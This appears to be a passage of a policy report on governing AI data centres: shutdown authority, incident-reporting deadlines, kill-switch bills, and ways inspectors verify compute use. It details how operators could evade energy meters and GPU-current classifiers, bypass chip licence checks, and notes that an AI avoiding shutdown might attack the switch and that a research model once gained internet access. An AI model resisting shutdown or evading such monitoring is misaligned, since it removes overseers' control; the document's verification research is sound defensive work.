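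The second pause followed another incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that internal use of the models resumed the same day. At the example site, a full two-week stop would have cost $6.7 million. OpenAI's losses depend on what other work its GPUs could do during the pause.

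These pauses stopped particular workloads and didn't require switching off a building. In August, OpenAI resumed work as it moved each workload to a more secure environment, starting with safety research. A tenant in our leased hall could pause and resume workloads the same way, but would still owe rent on idle GPUs.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A model that reaches a "critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Such a policy is voluntary at first, but California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring a promised pause could break state law.

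The same management decided when to restart. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified the fixes.

### Who can order a stop

| Who | Legal ground | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of its own job, and its safety policy | Can't reach copies on other companies' hardware |
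| Cloud provider | Suspension terms in the service contract | May owe damages if the terms don't cover the case |
| Colocation operator | Lease and safety duties | Other tenants may share the same plant |
| Utility or grid operator | Connection contract and grid-emergency rules | Must have a reason related to the grid |
| Fire service | Emergency powers at the scene | Last only as long as the danger |
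| Court | An order against a named company | Takes time, and needs evidence and a defendant |
| AI regulator | In the EU, power over models on the market | No equivalent power in the US or UK |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an AI system quickly. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the government's realistic option is to go to court. In our leased hall, a judge could order the colocation operator to open the breakers, but a government lawyer would first have to find the building and explain why the operator should cut off a paying customer's power.

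Disconnecting the site's network by force is no easier. It could mean contacting many internet carriers, and missing one would leave the site connected. Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers to do this ill-suited, untested or both.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The rule applies to models on the market, so it appears not to cover those still in training. It also gives the Commission no authority over a data centre's electricity supply.

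The parties can fill some of these gaps by contract. The lease could name the people who may request an emergency stop, give the operator 30 minutes to comply, and protect it from claims if it acts in good faith.

### Incident reports and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 | Data-centre and cloud providers | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification, then normally a final report within a month | In force through national laws |
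| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| UK 2018 regulations | Cloud providers, among others | 72 hours | In force |
| UK bill | Adds data-centre operators | 24 hours, then a full report within 72 | Not yet law |
| US CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure companies | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | Not in force |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding an incident is material | In force |
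| US defence rules | Defence contractors | 72 hours | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Under the 2024 regulation implementing NIS2, a data-centre provider must report any complete loss of service, however short, and any compromise of physical access. Planned maintenance doesn't count. The provider would therefore have 24 hours to report an emergency power cut at a leased hall in Germany, even if there had been no attack.

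The UK bill would require operators to tell affected customers after filing the full report and to keep them informed. It also covers significant security incidents that haven't yet disrupted a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The House of Lords was due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* names Ofcom, the communications regulator, as the regulator for data centres.

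A new clause in the bill deals with incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller points out in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident, while reports of near misses remain voluntary. Miller has an interest in stricter rules because his company monitors AI agents, but near misses are often the first warning. The government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

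CIRCIA, a US law passed in 2022, is not binding until its final rule takes effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on 11 November. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), it is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they are small. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the proposed rule would also require companies to preserve records.

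California's law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so it might not require a developer to report a theft that causes neither.

One intrusion in our leased hall could create separate reporting duties for the colocation operator, the cloud provider and the developer. Their reporting periods may start at different times, because each usually runs from when that company became aware of the intrusion. The contracts should require each company to tell the other two within a few hours.

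### A shutdown capability required by law

Several legislators want governments to have an AI "kill switch". In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install shutdown equipment, hold regular exercises, and take corrective measures before restarting. They would receive as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, but the government resisted them, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

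Two US congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). It would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes other bills and a failed attempt in September to rush one through the Senate. An Australian bill would also require shutdown mechanisms, but Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that Parliament has not scheduled further debate on it.

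Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Sobel's equipment and exercises would address part of that problem and ensure that operators learn, before an emergency, whether the generators start when they shouldn't.

The strongest objection to a shutdown switch is that attackers could use it. A criminal who took over the example site's shutdown system could cost its customers $480,000 a day and demand a ransom. A national system that controlled many sites would be far more dangerous. Ninety-one sites like the GB200 version together draw 2 gigawatts, and stopping them all at once could destabilise the Texas grid. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to attack the switch, and Colgan and colleagues warn that it might compromise the computers that carry the shutdown order.

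The objection is convincing against a remote switch, but much weaker against requiring operators to be able to shut down their own sites. A law could require each operator to shut down within, say, an hour of receiving a verified order, using hand-operated breakers with no network connection. Two authorised people would confirm the order by calling back on a number they already had. Attackers would then have to deceive or coerce staff at every site separately.

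Manual shutdown is slower, and it fails if the operator is unwilling or nobody answers the phone. A regulator could test for both with unannounced drills, most of which could stop just short of opening the breakers. If stopping and restarting took two hours, one full shutdown a year would cost the example site perhaps $40,000, about the same as losing two GPUs for a year.

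## Showing outsiders what the site is used for

A regulator can order a shutdown only at a site it knows about, and a court will want evidence of what the site was doing. An inspector from outside the three companies therefore has to find out whether a site exists, how many chips it holds and what they are computing, and each question needs different evidence. A satellite image can reveal a new data centre but not what its tenants run, and complete records from one cluster don't help find another. Once inside, an inspector can verify the number of chips with serial numbers and random audits, so this is easier than finding the building or establishing what happens in it.

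### Finding the building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds and measures large sites. Researchers start with news, company statements and earlier satellite work. In the images, they look for three things that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Local permits often supply the address, the owner and the generators' capacity. The researchers then estimate the site's size from its cooling equipment:

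IT power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI's estimates for sites with less certain reference figures, such as those based on chip counts, were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. But it had tuned its model on the same reference data, and product specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers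 for cooling towers.

If an inspector's estimate of the H100 version's 14-megawatt IT load were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the inspector would expect between 7,100 and 14,000 H100s. Converting power into a chip count adds another error if the inspector assumes the wrong chip. If the chips were actually GB200s, 14 megawatts would run only about 7,700 of them, but they would do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 19,000 H100s.

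A gigawatt campus is almost impossible to hide. Stargate Abilene needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* adds that the huge chillers are hard to conceal.

The evidence that satellites can also find sites the size of our example comes from a single test, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. An image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, and the four it missed were all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Larger sites are probably easier to identify because they are more likely to have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

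The GB200 version uses dry coolers and has no cooling tower. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Our leased hall is even harder to identify, because an analyst who found it would see an ordinary data centre that had been there for years.

| Evidence | Gigawatt campus | New 20 MW building | Leased hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cleared land, new buildings, a substation | Probably visible, if the cooling is outdoors | Nothing new |
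| Cooling equipment | Gives a rough size | Gives a rough size | Serves other tenants too |
| Power connection | Large-load filings | An ordinary distribution connection | No application, but a rise in load |
| Purchase records | Many large orders | One order for 10,000 GPUs | The same order, perhaps in a cloud provider's name |

Power records can narrow the search, since data centres use electricity at a steady rate day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Inspectors could visit that many buildings in a few years, if governments let them in.

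Public records still have large gaps. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

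All of this assumes the owner isn't hiding the site. A government that wanted to conceal one could bury the cooling equipment or build beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### The energy check

Once inspectors are at the site, the simplest check on its use is to compare a tenant's declaration with the electricity meter. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations take the H100 version 694 hours, or 29 days, so

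energy = 16.8 megawatts × 694 hours = 11.7 gigawatt-hours

If the tenant declares such a run but the meter recorded only 2 gigawatt-hours, the declaration can't be right. Even at 100 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the fastest format an H100 supports, the run would need about 2.3 gigawatt-hours, and no real run is that efficient. Nor can a tenant truthfully say the hall was idle all month if the meter recorded 11.7 gigawatt-hours.

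A reading that matches the declaration proves much less, because very different activities can use the same energy.

| What 11.7 GWh could have powered | Training operations |
|---|---|
| 16-bit training at 30% utilisation | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit training at 40% utilisation | 1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit training at 40% utilisation | 2 × 10^25 |
| Answering customers' requests | None |
| Filler computation to keep the load steady | None |

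Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a cheat could hide from the meter. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A cheat can run the declared work at the low end, let the inspector assume the high end, and spend the difference on something else:

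largest hidden computation = (energy saved on declared work + energy saved on overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the GPUs have left. In the worst case, it came to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. This is an upper bound, and a cheat may not be able to reach every extreme at once. Even so, a schedule designed to match an honest energy total hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The upper bound fell to 0.059 if the inspector could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

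In 29 days, the H100 version could do at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If H100s behave like A100s, which nobody has checked, 0.41 of that could be hidden, or about 10^25 operations, just enough for a run at the European threshold. At the lower figure of 0.059, about 1.5 × 10^24 operations could be hidden in 29 days, though someone cheating could still accumulate 10^25 in about 200 days.

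### Identifying the work from one GPU's current

Measuring the current in much finer detail can reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes an experiment on a single NVIDIA H200. The researchers clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million readings a second. Of these, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other states, such as sorting, matrix arithmetic or sitting idle. The AI traces came from 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

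A classifier sorted the traces into these three classes with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55 per cent. Training is recognisable mainly by a brief dip in current at the end of each step, when the weights are updated. The current dips because the speed of the memory limits the update.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which made training 28 to 69 per cent slower on the models they timed. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the traces for three of the disguises. The fourth disguise hid small, occasional weight updates in long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of its traces. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

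These results come from one card running models that fit on one GPU. In a 10,000-GPU run, each chip spends part of every step waiting for the others, so its current would look different. The inference traces also covered only the time when the model was reading prompts, not when it was generating text. The H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable. The H100s in an eight-GPU server normally share a power supply through a common board, so an inspector might have to measure whole servers.

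Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach, using 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. His detector learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. He also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. One labelled all of his declared prompt-reading as training, and the other missed one hidden training run.

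The weakness of Kimpson's method is the reference recording. If an operator forgets to include a declared activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms and the inspector notices. But an operator who secretly trains during the recording can make the detector miss disguised training later, without causing any alarms. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the detector miss the best-hidden run entirely, though it still caught ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the detector with training of their own, disguised to closely resemble the declared work.

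### From one probe to 10,000 GPUs

An inspector may not need a probe on every GPU. A hidden job would have to use about 790 H100s continuously to reach 10^25 operations within a year. Probes on 37 GPUs chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one of those 790. But the operator could see the probes and run the job elsewhere, so the inspector would have to move the probes without warning or put them on every server.

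False alarms are a bigger problem when every GPU has a probe. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 10,000 detectors would raise about 1,100 alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of GPUs changed at once, as they would in a large training job, but no one has tried this on a real cluster.

A single meter for the whole hall can do the job of thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that tracks the rhythm of training steps in a site's total power, even when the rhythm drifts. The meter has to take only two readings a second. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. Its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms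 a day at a site that never trained anything.

Only one of eight disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, defeated the method. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day, with a stricter alarm rule, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At the example site, a 29-day run disguised this way would take at least 56 days.

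These figures come from simulated power data. In the standard simulation, power swings also pass unchanged from the chips to the meter, but a well-run site may smooth them to protect the grid. Rack batteries would remove most of the swings, so the inspector's meter should go between the batteries and the servers. Meta's filler program might hide the swings even there, because it keeps the GPUs themselves drawing power. An operator could then hide training with little loss of speed, and would have a legitimate reason for running the program.

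### Network records and signed statements

Inspectors can also record what the machines send to each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that taps a cluster's traffic and keeps evidence that two parties could both rely on even if they distrust each other. Someone must still compare the evidence with the declared work, and the proposal doesn't cover finding undeclared sites. Taps at the building's outer connection would miss almost all traffic between GPUs. In the GB200 version, the GPUs can send up to about 500 terabytes a second between racks and 18 times as much within them, so taps on this traffic would have to keep short summaries or samples.

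In attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement about its own identity and the software it has loaded, and an inspector checks the signature. This works well for showing that a known GPU started with approved software, but it doesn't show what the tenant did next unless that software also keeps a trustworthy log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on such records of how a model was trained. But as TEE.fail showed, someone who can open a server may be able to steal the signing keys, and the party being inspected owns the server. Attestation also doesn't reveal unlisted GPUs, because the inspector wouldn't know to check them.

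### Repeating part of the run

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer keeps the checkpoints, the code and a record of which data it used in which order. The inspector picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training from that point to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's saved version.

A 29-day run with a checkpoint every 14 minutes has about 3,000 segments. If the developer had falsified a tenth of them, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one falsified segment. Repeating 30 segments takes 70,000 GPU-hours, which costs $140,000 at $2 an hour, or 1 per cent of the price of the run. A separate cluster of 200 H100s that both sides trust would need about two weeks. The comparison between the repeated and original results must allow for small differences, since the same calculation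 can give slightly different results on different machines.

This is strong evidence that the declared run happened, but it can't rule out undeclared work. It is most useful together with the energy check, because the inspector learns how much electricity the declared work needs and can ask what used the rest. The trusted cluster has to handle the developer's weights, code and data, so it should stay in the building and release only the result of the comparison.

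### Inspectors, paperwork and staff

On-site inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material, site visits, remote surveillance and satellite images. The most demanding form, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. At our example site, inspectors could follow cables, check seals on meters and count GPUs in a few days, but they couldn't tell what a GPU was calculating by looking at it.

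Records can cover the time between inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total computation twice a year, supported by allocation logs and bills. Belfield suggests checking such usage reports against inspections. A provider colluding with a cheating customer could falsify its logs and bills, but making them match readings from a meter that someone else controls would be harder.

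People who work at the site may know things that no instrument records. A hidden run would probably involve researchers, cloud administrators and some of the colocation operator's staff, any of whom could report it. Whistleblower schemes are cheap and need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal or frightened those people are.

### Two ways to organise the checks

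Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems according to where the chips are. Inspectors must stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that are hidden. In their review of eight proposals, the first problem gets most of the attention. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less computation, because smaller sites are harder to find, while monitored chips remain as easy to watch.

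In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an inspector has to establish that a country's declared models were made as claimed and have the required properties, that its known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no large hidden sites. They propose six layers of checks that could each cover all of this: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

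They consider thousands of advanced chips working for several months, which includes our example site, but they think it may be more practical to watch only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The table compares the methods as they would apply to the site.

| Method | Trade secrets at risk | Readiness | What cheating requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy meter | Size and timing of jobs | Available now | Matching an honest total |
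| Fast meter for the hall | Length of each training step | Works in simulations | More computation, or a filler program |
| Probe on a GPU | Type of work, perhaps model design | Works on one GPU | Slower training, or a spoiled reference |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Designs only | Defeating the tap or disguising traffic |
| Attestation | Which software runs | Partly available | Opening a server and stealing keys |
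| Repeated computation | Weights, code and data | Needs a trusted cluster and more research | Data or code built to pass the test |
| On-site inspection | Whatever inspectors see | Available now | Moving or hiding equipment |
| Staff reports and interviews | Whatever staff know | Available now | Keeping everyone silent |

The least intrusive methods tend to be the easiest to fool, but the hall meter is a partial exception. It reveals little beyond the length of a training step, yet defeating it could double the cost of a run if the operator has no excuse for smoothing its power load. A regulator choosing one new technology to develop could reasonably start with the hall meter.

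### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Some researchers want the hardware to prevent violations as well as report them. Petrie and Aarne call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An extra "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip checks the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, and can stop the chip. A secure enclosure protects both. Tampering leaves visible traces in the milder version and permanently disables the chip in the stricter one. The parties can update the rules only if enough of them approve.

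Building this into new chips would give the best protection, but it would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. A quicker option is to replace the network card beside each chip with one that contains the guarantee processor. In the GB200 version, though, the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data without using their network cards. The replacement card would therefore miss much of the work inside the rack, which could reach 10^24 operations in about 161 days.

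A firmware update could make a chip stop working unless it periodically obtains a new licence. That is faster still, but an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes bypass the signature check by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage as it starts.

Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, or about 5 per cent if regulations required it. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the H100 version costs about $530 million, so 5 per cent would be about $27 million. Owners may worry more about control than cost. A chip controlled by a remote authority is a shutdown switch, which brings its own dangers, and a country is unlikely to install one designed by its rival unless it can inspect every part. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the design to be open source.

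### Whether overlapping checks are enough

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers. Even weak layers help if a cheat has to get past all of them. For example, if three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they have an 88 per cent chance. The staff-based layers could start soon, but Baker and colleagues accept that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

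The calculation depends on the checks being independent, and some aren't. A filler program could weaken both the hall meter and the probes, and an operator who controls the building could interfere with several instruments in one night. More importantly, checks at a declared site don't test for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues write that a cheat will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that part is the search for hidden sites, and that if it fails, inspectors will monitor only what countries choose to show them.

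Splitting a site into smaller halls makes it harder to find. Ten halls with 1,000 H100s each would draw about 1.7 megawatts apiece, in the range where the satellite classifier failed, and low-bandwidth training could let them share one training run. But the operator would need more staff, who might talk, and 10,000 chips that can't be traced through the manufacturer's records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips are untraced, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

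Which side is right depends largely on the limit being enforced. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in a month but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. A ban on runs above 10^27 could therefore still work if a few sites of this size went undiscovered, as long as nobody joined them together or hid one ten times larger. Enforcing a ban on runs above 10^25 would require finding every such site, which nobody can currently promise to do. Better algorithms will push regulators towards the lower limit, so overlapping checks are likely to be more useful in the next few years than later.

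### A trial at full scale

A trial could fill the gap that the published experiments leave between one GPU and a whole data centre. The owner of the GB200 version could rent out one of its four halls, with 2,520 GPUs, for a week, which would cost about $850,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. One team would run declared inference and, on days chosen at random, hide a training job in it. A second team would try to detect the job using a hall meter, probes on a random sample of servers, and repeated computation. The days without a hidden job would show how often the second team raises false alarms.

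The hiding team should be free to adapt after each attempt, which the published experiments didn't allow. Both teams should run every test with and without power smoothing. A third group could try to reconstruct the model's design from the inspectors' data, to measure how much the checks reveal.

A separate trial could test the search for sites. The organisers would pick a region where they already knew every hall above 10 megawatts, including leased ones, then give analysts satellite images and utility records and ask them which halls held AI chips. If the analysts missed most of the leased halls, an agreement with a limit near 10^25 would need chip records good enough to make the search unnecessary. If the hall meter failed whenever the load was smooth, regulators would have to decide whether an operator may smooth its load to protect the grid, even though this hides its training rhythm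 from inspectors.
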